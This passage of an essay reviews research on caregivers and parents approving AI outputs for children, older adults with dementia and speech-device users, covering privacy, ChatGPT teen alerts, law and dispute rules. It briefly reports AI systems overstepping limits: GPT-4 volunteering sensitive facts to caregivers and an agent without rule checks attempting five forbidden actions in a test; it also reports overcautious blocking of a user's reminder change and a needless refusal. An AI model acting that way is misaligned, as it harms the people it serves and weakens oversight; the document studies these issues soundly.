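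Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not be enough to enforce a rule based on roles, because the software must also establish who is present before it looks up what that person may see. It usually relies on a password, which shows only that the person knows the password. If a mother signs in as her son, the software opens everything he is allowed to see, including whatever the rule was meant to keep from her, and the access log records that he read it. She can do this without typing a message, and even if she types one, "Can we move Thursday's appointment?" could have come from either of them. A teenager can also pretend to be his mother.

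The problem is probably worse at home, where families share tablets and often stay signed in. If a father picks up his daughter's tablet and asks a chatbot with memory what "I" was worried about last week, the answer may reveal her worries. Private information can also pass from the approver to the recipient. Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues give the example of a parent who tells a doctor how hard it is to cope with a child's illness, and whose child later reads this in the portal.

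Some protections don't require knowing who is present. A rule against volunteering sensitive facts would have prevented both of GPT-4's breaches, because the caregiver had not asked for the information in either case. Teenagers and caregivers interviewed for *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* suggested going further and leaving confidential discussions out of the notes that both can read. An assistant could similarly keep some conversations out of its memory, but it might then lack information that matters in a later conversation.

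### Older adults who choose who knows what

Older people with failing memories also keep secrets from their caregivers. Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, interviewed ten older adults, each with a caregiver, three times over about three weeks. The older adults were 64 to 86, lived on modest means and said their thinking had declined more than is usual for their age. They typically told each helper only what that helper needed to know. A neighbour who drove someone to an appointment would learn the time and place but not the reason for the visit or who else was helping.

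Many hid the most from their own children. An 86-year-old woman who used a wheelchair and a catheter needed a neighbour's help to dress every morning. She left her front door unlocked for the neighbour and took care that her son didn't find out. He worked full time and had three children, and she wanted to stay independent of him for as long as she could.

If her son approved her assistant's messages, a reminder that the neighbour was coming at eight would reveal what she is hiding from him. For her, he is the one person who must not know, though a designer might think him the obvious person to inform because he is family and would want to help. Lee and colleagues conclude that designers should not assume that full transparency between caregivers is good for the older adult.

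But an unlocked door is a risk, and if she had told her son, he might have solved it with a key safe. The researchers also saw rooms so cluttered that walking through them was dangerous, and heard about skipped meals and cancelled doctors' appointments, none of which the caregivers had mentioned. One wife let her husband show off his system of alarms and notes, then whispered to a researcher that he often missed essentials, which she quietly took care of. Lee and colleagues suggest that an assistant might notice such decline early, pass a small, practical task to a neighbour, and later send distant family a brief summary. Nobody in the study tried this, and the participants could all still give informed consent, so the study offers little evidence about advanced dementia.

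People who do share access often share more than they realise. Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues (2018), in *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, interviewed ten patients in their sixties and early seventies. Four had given a caregiver access to their portal, all by sharing their password, although their hospital offered proxy accounts to anyone who filled in paper forms. Patients didn't know how much their caregivers could see. They generally didn't want a caregiver to learn about a stigmatised illness, or anyone but a spouse to see their bills.

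*When Care Expands and Control Declines* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among terminally ill patients, based on interviews with 21 patients, 11 family caregivers and eight doctors at three hospitals in mainland China. Eighteen of the patients had given relatives their portal login. Thirteen used end-of-life services such as online counselling, and some of them talked to an AI companion. Relatives with the password could read those conversations too. One woman did not want her daughter to see messages she had written to her late mother and a former partner, but the daughter already had her phone, and the woman no longer had the energy to close the accounts.

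Relatives rarely meant harm. One started checking a patient's blood pressure readings because the patient couldn't understand them, then went on to read the doctor's notes and the patient's questionnaires about mood and pain, assuming that a shared account meant permission to see everything in it. Another checked the readings every day to decide whether to call the doctor, and a patient might well lose something important if that access ended.

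Patients mostly had a choice between sharing everything and sharing nothing. One spent an afternoon trying to change a health app's settings, couldn't tell what the options did and left them alone for fear of making things worse. Meng and colleagues therefore propose a few ready-made bundles instead of dozens of switches. A named caregiver might see current readings and medicines, while counselling conversations stay private. In an emergency, doctors would get temporary access to the records they need, with a written reason kept for someone to review. Latulipe and colleagues describe a similar idea called *break-glass* access, after the glass over a fire alarm.

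As a general rule, it seems best to tell approvers everything their decision requires and nothing more. A daughter who sets the times of her father's medication reminders needs to know his prescriptions and when he sleeps, but not what he tells the assistant about his marriage. The rule is harder to apply when she reviews whole conversations, because he may talk about both his medication and his marriage in the same one.

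Somebody also has to find out what the recipient wants kept private. Meng and colleagues recommend asking when a relative takes over the account, while the patient can still answer. They excluded patients whose cognitive impairment affected their understanding, so their interviews can't show what to do once it is too late to ask. The interview questions also raised risks that some patients had never considered. Six of the 21 patients had never thought of their health data as private, though they might still have minded if a son had read out their counselling notes.

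### Alerts that did not arrive

Alerts are supposed to tell parents about danger but not about ordinary conversations, so that families don't have to choose between total surveillance and total secrecy. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes what happened when testers tried to trigger an alert. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families on technology, and receives money from philanthropists and from some of the companies whose products it evaluates.

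The testers created more than a dozen new free accounts, linked each to a parent's account and kept the default settings. They posed as four girls aged 13 to 17, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

The testers did receive four alerts on two accounts that they used for weeks to send hundreds of other test messages. They used the first account before the teen version launched in August, and sent 541 messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for a crisis resource. Two alerts came, three hours and three days after the first such message. They used the second account after the launch, sent 251 of these messages, and also received two alerts, each within an hour of their testing on suicide and self-harm. Neither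 of these gave the time of the conversation, and no more came as the testers continued to write about those topics.

The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then writes that she wants to die would not trigger an alert. But the results could have other explanations, such as the fact that the older accounts had also sent many more alarming messages and so had many more chances to trigger an alert.

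After reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI attributed the missing alerts to a delay, saying that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. It has since added this to its help pages. The institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation. The delay probably explains some of the missing alerts but not all of them. It is a serious limitation in any case, because a mother who links the accounts on the night she becomes worried gets no alerts for most of that evening.

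OpenAI says it aims to notify parents within an hour of the message, and the alerts after the launch met that target. This is a clear improvement on November 2025, when, according to Engadget, Common Sense Media waited between 24 hours and more than 48 for alerts. But four alerts from two accounts can't show how often a real crisis leads to an alert.

A missed alert can do more harm than having no alerts if parents assume silence means everything is fine. The radiologists who overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked made the same mistake, even though they had the scan in front of them.

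### False alarms and dangerous parents

OpenAI could catch more crises by lowering its threshold for an alert, but most of the additional alerts would probably be false. Suppose that 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot in a week and 100 of them are in serious danger. These figures are invented, as are the error rates of the two detectors:

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real crises it flags | 90% | 60% |
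| Share of other teenagers it flags | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real crises flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Crises missed | 10 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 38% |

The sensitive detector wrongly flags only one teenager in a hundred, but because so few are in danger, 11 of every 12 alerts are false. The strict one sends far fewer false alarms but misses four times as many crises. Human reviewers can remove some false alarms, but this takes time and lets a stranger read the conversation. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that teenagers in different countries express distress differently, so a reviewer may misread it.

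A false alarm can stop a teenager from confiding. If a boy asks for help with a short story about a suicide and his parents confront him at dinner, he may take his next question, which could be about himself, to a chatbot that has no alerts. His parents may also take the next alert less seriously. Josh Golin of Fairplay, who thinks parents should know when a child is struggling, told Engadget that companies should first test alerts on a small group and check whether they leave teenagers better off. Whether teenagers benefit would be a much better measure than the number of alerts sent.

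Even a correct alert can go to the wrong person. One of the institute's four test characters was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. In one test message, she warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure, and ChatGPT clearly failed her if nobody found out. But that alert might have put her in more danger.

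To avoid this, the company would have to recognise when the harm comes from someone at home. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) found little sign that companies look for this. It examined 17 published lists of the categories that safety software and tests use. Of the 144 categories with a clear enough definition, 104 described what a model might say, 25 what a user might intend, and 15 the user's own condition or the effects on the user. None covered a child revealing that another person was hurting them. "Child abuse" appeared often, but only as something a model must not encourage or depict.

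Egal and Taskin also wrote five messages modelled on how children disclose abuse, such as mentioning it in passing during homework, and sent them to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open, gentle follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. They did much worse when the child mentioned her own injuries in passing, which is closer to how children usually disclose abuse. The test was small and used invented messages, but it suggests that software could detect Amara's suicidal thoughts, miss their cause and notify her father.

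Adding the missing category would not be enough. Children often say that a parent shouted at them, so a sensitive detector would refer thousands of ordinary families to child-protection services that already receive too many referrals. And if the software correctly identifies an abusive parent but can contact only the linked parent, there is nobody suitable to alert.

### What the law requires

US law gives parents the strongest rights over what young children type. For children under 13, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's personal information, and to let parents review that information and have it deleted. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the updated rules. A parent could probably use the right of review to obtain much of what a ten-year-old has told a chatbot. COPPA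 gives parents no such right once a child turns 13, which is ChatGPT's minimum age.

Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a parent can usually see a child's medical records. There are exceptions for care the child can legally consent to alone, and a provider can also refuse access if it reasonably believes the parent has abused or may endanger the child. State law determines which care a minor can consent to, and Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues count 56 sets of rules across the states and territories. A 2024 Idaho law, for example, gives parents access to nearly all of a minor's health information.

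The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, added pressure to release records electronically. Doctors may withhold information to prevent substantial harm, but according to Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues, protecting a teenager's confidentiality or trust does not qualify by itself. A patient can ask for privacy, but the doctor may not "improperly encourage" the request, so a doctor who suggests it to a nervous 15-year-old takes a legal risk. These rules don't normally apply to consumer chatbots, because HIPAA covers health providers, insurers and the firms that work for them.

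Laws about dangerous conversations mostly send the information to someone other than parents. California's law on companion chatbots, as passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services but does not require them to tell a parent. Federal law requires online companies that learn of apparent child sexual exploitation to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. That route works even when the offender is the parent. The parental alerts in ChatGPT and Meta AI go beyond both duties.

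The UK has the clearest rule about telling children that someone is watching them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has applied its Children's Code since September 2021 to online services that children are likely to use. A service with parental controls must explain them to the child in age-appropriate terms. If parents can monitor the child's activity or track their location, the service must "provide an obvious sign to the child when they are being monitored". Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law. Children in the UK also have the right to see their own personal data. If a child is mature enough to understand this right, a company should normally respond to the child and should not give the data to a parent without the child's agreement.

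COPPA requires notice to the parent but not to the child. California included a rule much like the British one in a 2022 law on designing services for children, but NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has been fighting the law in court since then.

A teenager who accepts an invitation to link ChatGPT accounts has had some notice, but she may have forgotten it eight months later when she types something she wouldn't want her father to know. The British code calls for a sign while the monitoring is going on, which suggests that an on-screen reminder would be safer than a single invitation. For children too young to read, the code recommends audio or video. A reading robot could tell a four-year-old, before the story starts, that her mother can see her answers.

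## When the approver and the recipient want different things

Recipients who know what the approver does can object to it. For example, a child can object to her mother seeing her answers, or a man to his daughter editing his assistant's messages. How a product should respond depends on why the approver and the recipient disagree.

Suppose a man with dementia asks his AI assistant most evenings to ring his old friend Frank. His daughter has to approve his calls, and she always refuses this one. She could have at least four kinds of reason.

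She may be *mistaken about him*. She may think the calls with Frank upset him because he goes quiet afterwards, when he is only tired. She needs better information, which she could get by sitting with him during a call or asking him straight afterwards.

They may *hold different values*. She knows he enjoys the calls, but he and Frank spend them betting small sums on horses, and she thinks gambling is wrong. More evidence that he enjoys himself won't change her mind. Somebody has to decide whose values apply to his pocket money, and presumably his should if he can afford to lose it.

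Her own interests may be influencing her. If the calls wake her before an early shift, she and her father can agree on an earlier time. If Frank has been urging her father to change a will that favours her, moving the calls won't help, and someone else should decide about them.

Or *his wishes may have changed*. He quarrelled with Frank ten years ago and told her never to put Frank's calls through, and she has kept her promise. He has since forgotten the quarrel or stopped caring about it. They don't disagree about any facts, so the question is whether to follow his old wish or his present one. For something as small as a phone call, his present wish seems the better guide. But if Frank once cheated him out of his savings, the old instruction protects him from a danger he no longer remembers.

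The software records the same refused call in all four cases. It could prompt the daughter for a reason, but people often have several and give the most respectable one, sometimes sincerely. A daughter who badly needs her sleep may come to believe that the calls upset him. Ruling out a mistake first makes sense because correcting one takes little effort and neither person has to give anything up. If a trial call goes well and she still refuses, she has some other reason.

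### What parents want chatbots to tell children

Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*. Each parent read up to 12 invented exchanges, each with one question from a child and one reply from a chatbot, and said how the reply should change. Because the researchers chose exchanges that four other parents had found realistic but disagreed about, the interviews show what parents want in contested cases, not how often ordinary conversations worry them.

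| What parents wanted the chatbot to do | Parents, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining what is wrong with the request | 19 |
| Find out what the child means, or offer emotional support | 17 |
| Send the child to a person who can help | 16 |
| Refuse, or leave something out | 14 |
| Use language and ideas suited to the child's age | 9 |

More parents wanted the chatbot to explain or ask questions than wanted it to hold something back. Only six asked for an outright refusal, and they wanted the chatbot to give its reasons.

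In one exchange, a child asks for the easiest way to open a door without a key, and the chatbot declines, citing safety and the law. One parent wanted it to tell the child that a locked door is locked for a reason. Another thought the question was ambiguous and that a chatbot that refused without asking seemed broken. A boy locked out after school and a boy trying to get into his sister's room could type the same words. Asking about the child's situation would settle many apparent disagreements between parent and child, because most parents would happily help the first boy.

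Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies have complained that the products undermine parental authority. Five parents in these interviews had a narrower objection, which was that they did not want the chatbot to suggest ways around rules. For example, when a child asked how to reach a social platform that the school blocks, the chatbot advised against getting around the block but suggested waiting until the child was home. Some parents thought this gave the child an idea he might not have had. The suggestion respected the school's rule, but the chatbot could not know whether the family had its own rule. It could have told the child to ask his parents whether he may use the platform at home.

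Driscoll and colleagues interviewed no children, partly because some of the exchanges were unsuitable for them. The little direct evidence of what children want from a supervised chatbot suggests a conflict with parents over confiding. Ten of the 24 parents wanted the chatbot to send the child to a parent or the family. The teenagers Yu and colleagues interviewed treated chatbots as confidants. A chatbot that refers every hard question to a parent is not much use as a confidant, especially to a girl who would put off seeing a doctor to keep her parents from finding out.

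Five of the parents feared that children would come to depend on a chatbot, and the teenagers in Yu's study shared that fear. Seven parents wanted the chatbot to suggest other help, such as a helpline or a school counsellor, and some recognised that a child may not want to go to a parent. A reply that answers the question and then suggests talking to an aunt or a counsellor would probably satisfy more parents and teenagers than one that only refers the child to their parents.

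Parents also disagreed with one another, often wanting different replies even when they had the same worry about an exchange. A company therefore can't make "what parents want" its default without choosing between parents. A parent's wish for tight limits also doesn't settle what is good for the child. Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier research which found that relying heavily on restrictions can leave children less able to regulate their own use of technology.

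### When an older person's control should pass to someone else

Unlike a child, who normally gains control over time, a person with dementia loses it. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) asked 16 healthy older adults how they would feel about an AI agent that helps with bills, driving and other daily tasks. They also interviewed nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. Participants responded to illustrated stories rather than a working product, and most came from senior centres in lower-income neighbourhoods.

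The healthy participants wanted an agent that did only what they told it. People with memory problems wanted it to be more active and to speak up for them once they could no longer do so themselves. The caregivers felt responsible for the older adult and wanted control of the agent. Older adults and their caregivers therefore had different ideas about where control should go as the older adult loses it.

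One 70-year-old woman with memory problems wanted to name the agent in her legal papers, and include instructions for how she wanted to live her last days, while she still had the capacity to sign them. Another participant described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid that her son would stop loving her if she found another lawyer. The participant thought an agent could object on the friend's behalf, because the children could not accuse it, as they could a boyfriend, of wanting something for itself.

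The idea is attractive, but it works only if the son can't change the agent's instructions. If he controls the settings, he can stop the agent from objecting to his decisions. The company that runs the agent may also have its own interests, such as keeping the paying customer, who may well be the son.

The study is weak evidence about how families would divide control in practice. Only one of the nine people with memory problems reported a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, and all nine were well enough to consent. They also answered with their caregivers beside them, which could have made any distrust of the caregivers awkward to mention.

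Most of the healthy participants expected to notice when they could no longer manage something, or thought their families would step in. One of them, a 73-year-old woman, had seen this go wrong. Her 92-year-old mother-in-law had knocked off about four side mirrors and would not stop driving. She finally stopped when a mechanic told her he couldn't pass her car at its inspection.

The mechanic had nothing to gain, and he could point to a rule about the car without judging her mind. But he succeeded by luck, since a car in better condition would have passed however badly she drove. The other options for who decides when to transfer control have more serious weaknesses. The older adult may be losing the judgement needed to notice the problem. The caregiver gains power from the transfer, and caregivers tend to underrate how well the person's life is going. An agent that sees every unpaid bill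 might notice the problem first, but if it also decides when to transfer control, a software company is in effect deciding when a customer stops running her own affairs.

The most promising answer is for the person to set the conditions in advance. For example, a woman could write that if she pays the same bill twice in two months, her son should start approving payments above $200. This condition is easy to check and transfers control over large payments only. She still controls her music, her calls and whether the assistant tells her son about her driving. People may well want different rules for different subjects. One man with memory problems said that his children would need to know if he often made spending mistakes, while a woman worried that her children could ask the agent about her driving and it would "rat you out".

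These conditions will sometimes give false alarms, because a frozen website can make anyone pay twice. Someone without a stake in the result, such as her doctor, should therefore confirm the problem before the transfer becomes permanent. She should also be able to regain control. An infection can leave an older person badly confused for a few days, and a son who takes over her payments during that time should have to return control to her once she recovers.

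Many people will not have set any conditions by the time they are needed. Several healthy participants did not want an agent yet, and many feared that adopting one would somehow make dementia more likely. But if a person starts using an agent only after her decline has begun, the agent will not have interacted with her before it, and she may no longer be able to say what she would have wanted.

### When the words are the recipient's own

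Approval matters more when the output is the user's own speech. A pupil can object to a confusing explanation that a tutor approved, but someone who uses a speech device may need the phrase a therapist removed in order to complain. Listeners also treat what the device says as the user's own words, so an approver's edit could make the user seem to agree to an operation or insult a sister.

Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues (2025), in *Helping or Homogenizing?*, studied 16 trainee speech therapists choosing words for imaginary children. On a tablet, the trainees marked areas of photographs that would play a spoken word when the child pressed them, so pressing a sister's face might play her name. Each trainee prepared two photographs with ordinary commercial software and two with a prototype in which GPT-4o suggested the words.

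The trainees kept 61.8% of the model's 178 suggestions unchanged, edited 4.5% and deleted 33.7%. Zastudil and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance. That seems a little harsh, since the trainees deleted a third, and most of those had nothing to do with what was happening in the picture. They also added 35 words of their own, most of them personal to the child.

A more serious problem is that the model and the trainees supplied almost no words for building relationships. These made up 5.3% of the words chosen with the ordinary software (about five of 94) but only 0.7% of those chosen with the prototype (one of 153). The counts are small, so chance could explain some of the difference, and the researchers had told the model to concentrate on objects and activities. But the trainees could have added social words and almost never did. Reviewing a list of suggestions draws attention to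 what is on it, so a reviewer can overlook missing words, which the child then can't use.

The trainees worked faster with the prototype and were more confident in the results, although the pictures were more alike and more often had too many words. No AAC users took part, so the study can't show which version a child would have preferred.

People who approve every word themselves can still feel that a model influences what they say. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who lost his speech as a teenager, talks by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how he recorded his messages for seven months, trained a model on them to finish his sentences, and then used it for three months. By two measures, he remained the author of nearly everything he said. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, and he rated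 his control over how the app represented his voice at an average of 3.94 out of 5.

But the model learned from an edited version of his speech, because he avoided swear words and certain jokes while recording and then filtered out more before training. He noticed that the suggestions pulled conversations towards familiar subjects, and he once accepted an ending he had not planned because it was accurate. People reading his screen sometimes took the model's suggestions for his own words before he had accepted them. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) warns that listeners may wrongly believe that the AI controls the message, which could make them take the speaker less seriously.

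The company that provides a synthetic voice can also change how its user sounds. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), Weinberg recalls spending a long time refining a synthetic voice that reflected his Argentine background. After the voice company ElevenLabs updated its model, the voice sometimes changed accent mid-sentence.

AAC users sometimes give up control willingly. In *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025), five AAC users tried four tools for making jokes during a conversation. One tool wrote the whole joke, and the user could only accept it or ask for another. Some participants preferred it to tools that gave them more say because it was faster, and a joke that comes too late falls flat. Another participant often read the suggestions and then typed an original joke. A therapist who bans ready-made sentences to keep a client's speech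 authentic is therefore also deciding how the client should talk.

Frisch and colleagues suggest that some AAC users may want people who know them well to offer words during a conversation, as long as the user makes the final choice. This reverses the usual roles, since the helper proposes and the speaker approves. It seems clearly better than approval by a therapist for anyone who can choose reliably, but it depends on knowing that the choice really is the speaker's.

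### How researchers test who is speaking

The history of *facilitated communication* shows how badly people can misjudge this. In the original method, a helper supports the hand or arm of someone with little or no speech while that person types. The messages often seemed to reveal abilities that nobody had suspected.

Researchers can test who is writing by showing the disabled person a picture that the helper can't see and asking the pair to type what it is. If the disabled person is the author, the answer should match the picture. *Controlled Studies*, a list of such tests compiled by critics of the method, describes a 2014 experiment by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi in which 11 pairs worked in familiar surroundings on tasks such as naming objects and pictures. The pairs typed the correct answer when the helper knew it, but gave only three answers in total that were at least partly correct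 when the helper didn't know the answer or couldn't see the keyboard. *Facilitated communication and authorship*, a 2014 systematic review of the experimental evidence, concluded that the helpers write the messages.

Most helpers seem to have been sincere. In experiments that Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow published in 2003, students tried to sense another person's answers to simple questions by feeling that person's muscle movements. The other person was working with the researchers and never heard the questions. The students still answered easy questions correctly far more often than chance would predict, and they believed that much of the influence on the answers came from the other person. A helper's sincere belief that she is only passing on someone's words is therefore poor evidence that she is.

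These mistakes have done serious harm. In one case from the 1990s, a father had to leave home and have no contact with his son for six months after two helpers typed accusations of sexual abuse in the son's name. Tests then showed that the son's typed answers were right only when the helper knew the answer. In another case, a person could not pass on any information through a helper but could do so perfectly with picture cards, and preferred them. The helper's messages could easily have drawn attention away from a method that worked.

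In newer versions of the method, the helper holds up a letter board and gives prompts without guiding the person's hand. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that a forthcoming review led by AAC expert Ralf Schlosser found 5,856 published studies that mention these versions. None met the review's criteria for an adequate test of authorship. The newer methods are therefore unproven, which is a weaker conclusion than the one about the original method.

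Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist who defends the newer methods, objects that the review excluded evidence from eye tracking, movement and writing style. Other defenders argue that the tests make people so anxious that they fail. Anxiety could explain some wrong answers, but it is hard to see why it would disappear whenever the helper knows the answer. David Amaral, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, considers the picture test reasonable. He wants researchers to use it with enough people to find out whether the methods work for some of them, particularly those who go on to spell independently.

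*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of two writing styles, the disabled person's and the helper's, in text typed with physical support. This is some evidence against the view that helpers write everything. But as the researchers acknowledge, it does not show whose ideas the text expresses, so it would be a poor basis for believing an accusation or accepting consent to surgery.

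None of this casts doubt on people who use AAC without a helper. A woman who picks out letters with her eyes, with nobody touching or prompting her, is the author of what she writes.

A language model could recreate the problem. Suppose a helper chooses a topic, the model writes three fluent sentences, and the helper takes the man's glance to mean he has chosen one. He may have contributed very little to a sentence that sounds just like him. A therapist could adapt the picture test by showing him something that neither the helper nor the software knows about, and checking whether he can convey it. It has to be hidden from the software too because a model with access to a camera or his calendar might guess the answer. If he failed, it would show only that this setup does not convey what he means, and the therapist should look for one that does.

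### Rules for settling a dispute

The simplest rule is to let the approver decide. This *approver's veto* works well when the recipient is a young child, and for the many choices that parents may reasonably make for their family, such as which stories a robot tells. It is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible. But it gives the daughter who blocks Frank the same power whether she is protecting her father's savings or her own inheritance.

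A *recipient's veto* lets the recipient stop an output or reverse an edit. It should apply to any speech in the recipient's own name, because a device should not say something for a man who can show that he rejects it. But a veto can only stop things, so it can't get a girl an answer that her mother has blocked, or get the man his phone call. If both people have a veto, the recipient gets less than under either veto alone. Suppose a therapist rejects ten of a hundred phrases and the device's owner rejects a different ten. The owner is left with 80, although he wanted 90. For speech devices, it is better for the therapist to suggest phrases and the owner to choose.

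A *floor* is a set of protections that neither person can remove. AI companies already publish some such rules. For example, Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should behave. It distinguishes operators, who build products with Claude and give it standing instructions, from users, who talk to it. The January 2026 version lets operators limit what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

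If a family product treated a mother's settings like an operator's instructions, it would at least tell her 15-year-old daughter if it couldn't answer her question about contraception, so that she could ask someone else. A four-year-old listening to a story her mother ordered has less protection, because she may not count as a user. The constitution asks Claude to care about the well-being of people who aren't giving it instructions, but its specific guarantees are for users.

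OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, also ranks a developer's instructions above a user's and includes some rules that neither can override. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18. Under these, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support from people offline, and treat them neither as small children nor as adults. It should also avoid helping them hide unsafe behaviour from their caregivers. That last principle would clearly cover a girl who wants to hide that she is taking a friend's leftover pills. It is less clear whether it covers one who wants to see a doctor about contraception without telling her mother, and parents would disagree about which secrets are unsafe.

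A floor has to be low for people with different values to accept it, so it leaves most everyday disputes open. For example, it guarantees that a boy in a religious household can find out how to get help in an emergency, but it does not settle whether he may read about atheism.

A *third party* is most useful when the approver's own interests are involved. For an older adult this might be another relative, a doctor or, in serious cases, a court, and for a teenager it might be a school counsellor. The third party takes time to reach and usually knows the family less well than the approver does, so it makes more sense to involve one in decisions with lasting effects, such as cutting someone off from a friend or taking over his payments, than in everyday ones like help with tonight's algebra. Until the third party decides, the product should choose whichever option is easier to undo. That would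 usually mean letting the man ring Frank but holding back a large transfer to Frank.

Finally, *control can shift* as a child grows up or an adult declines. Fixed ages are predictable and hard to manipulate, but they treat a cautious 14-year-old and a reckless one alike. Tests of capacity fit the person better, but someone has to run them, and an approver who does may be reluctant to find the recipient ready. For children, a reasonable compromise would be to hand over control of one subject at a time at set ages, and let parents do it sooner. A 13-year-old might control what she reads while her parents still control her spending. Parents who want to keep control past a set age should have to give someone else a reason.

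These rules work best in combination, because each suits a different cause of disagreement. When the approver is mistaken, a rule is rarely needed, because she will often give way once she sees how the recipient reacts. A clash of values calls for deciding in advance which subjects each person controls and setting minimum standards that neither can override. A conflict of interest calls for an outsider's judgment. When a recipient's wishes have changed, his current wish should usually win if the stakes are low, but as the stakes rise, an instruction he gave while he still had the capacity to decide deserves more weight.

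## Design choices and the evidence for them

No rule for settling disputes will help a recipient if the approver never notices the faulty output. The longest list of ways to keep reviewers alert comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is to step in when it fails. They argue that supervising AI agents wears down the very skills that supervision requires, and they propose six kinds of remedy:

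| Kind | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, choose whether and when to see it, answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind, and verify consequential steps explicitly |
| Design of decisions | Limits on what the agent may do without approval, review of related actions in one batch, automatic checks beforehand, screens that direct attention |
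| Monitoring | Tracking review time, disagreements and requests for more information; planted errors; audits of past decisions; checks on whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire |
| Training | Regular practice without AI, lessons on typical AI errors, learning to notice one's own flagging attention |
| Workload | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts shared among several people |
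| Roles | Reviewers who know the subject, who don't benefit from approving, and whose employer rewards scrutiny over speed |

Mitchell and colleagues base their case for these remedies on earlier research and tested none of them. They also wrote mainly for workplaces, where an employer can order a break. Their rule that approvers should not benefit from approval would disqualify many parents, because approving a story often gives the parent twenty minutes of quiet.

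### Sorting outputs by risk

Sorting spares an approver, such as the daughter with 100 messages a month, from checking everything, so that she has attention left for the outputs that could do harm. Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, describe software that sorts its possible actions into five classes:

- A0: record an event and contact nobody;
- A1: suggest something, such as looking into a change in sleep;
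- A2: take a reversible step that the care plan already allows, such as an agreed reminder;
- A3: share a summary or ask a professional to review the case, once a named person approves;
- A4: diagnose, change medication, restrain someone or deny a service, none of which the software has any means of doing.

Fixed rules outside the language model check each proposed action for consent (C), the roles of the people involved (R), any approval it needs (P) and the quality of the data behind it (Q). Each check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the action can go ahead only if

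C × R × P × Q = 1

and the estimated risk is within the range set for that action. Only then does the software weigh the remaining options by their benefit, possible harm, uncertainty and the work they create. Saving a daughter an hour of phone calls therefore can't make up for a missing consent.

In a test on 18 scripted situations, such as a withdrawn consent or a duplicated alert, the software did what it should in every one. Without the rule check, it passed 13 and attempted five forbidden actions. But Medda and Gong wrote the situations from the same requirements as the software, and no patient or carer took part. The test shows that the rules work as written. Turan's case for sorting also relies on a simulation, so the claim that sorting protects recipients is still supported mostly by argument. There is good evidence, though, that people miss a lot when they review everything.

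Sorting software can let a risky message through as routine, but it can also require approval for something the recipient could easily decide. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment who tried to change the time of a reminder. The app blocked the change until it had recognised a second person's face. A sensible sorting rule would be based on what the recipient can manage as well as what could go wrong.

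### Approving plans and reusable material

People readily approve small requests that they would question as part of a larger decision. An approver could review a month's topics, a collection of stories or a summary of a whole conversation rather than each request.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which a doctor approves AI-written messages to patients. The system, g-AMIE, runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and questions patients by text without giving a diagnosis or personal advice. It then writes a case summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A doctor edits these and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation, so she reviews each case once instead of approving every question.

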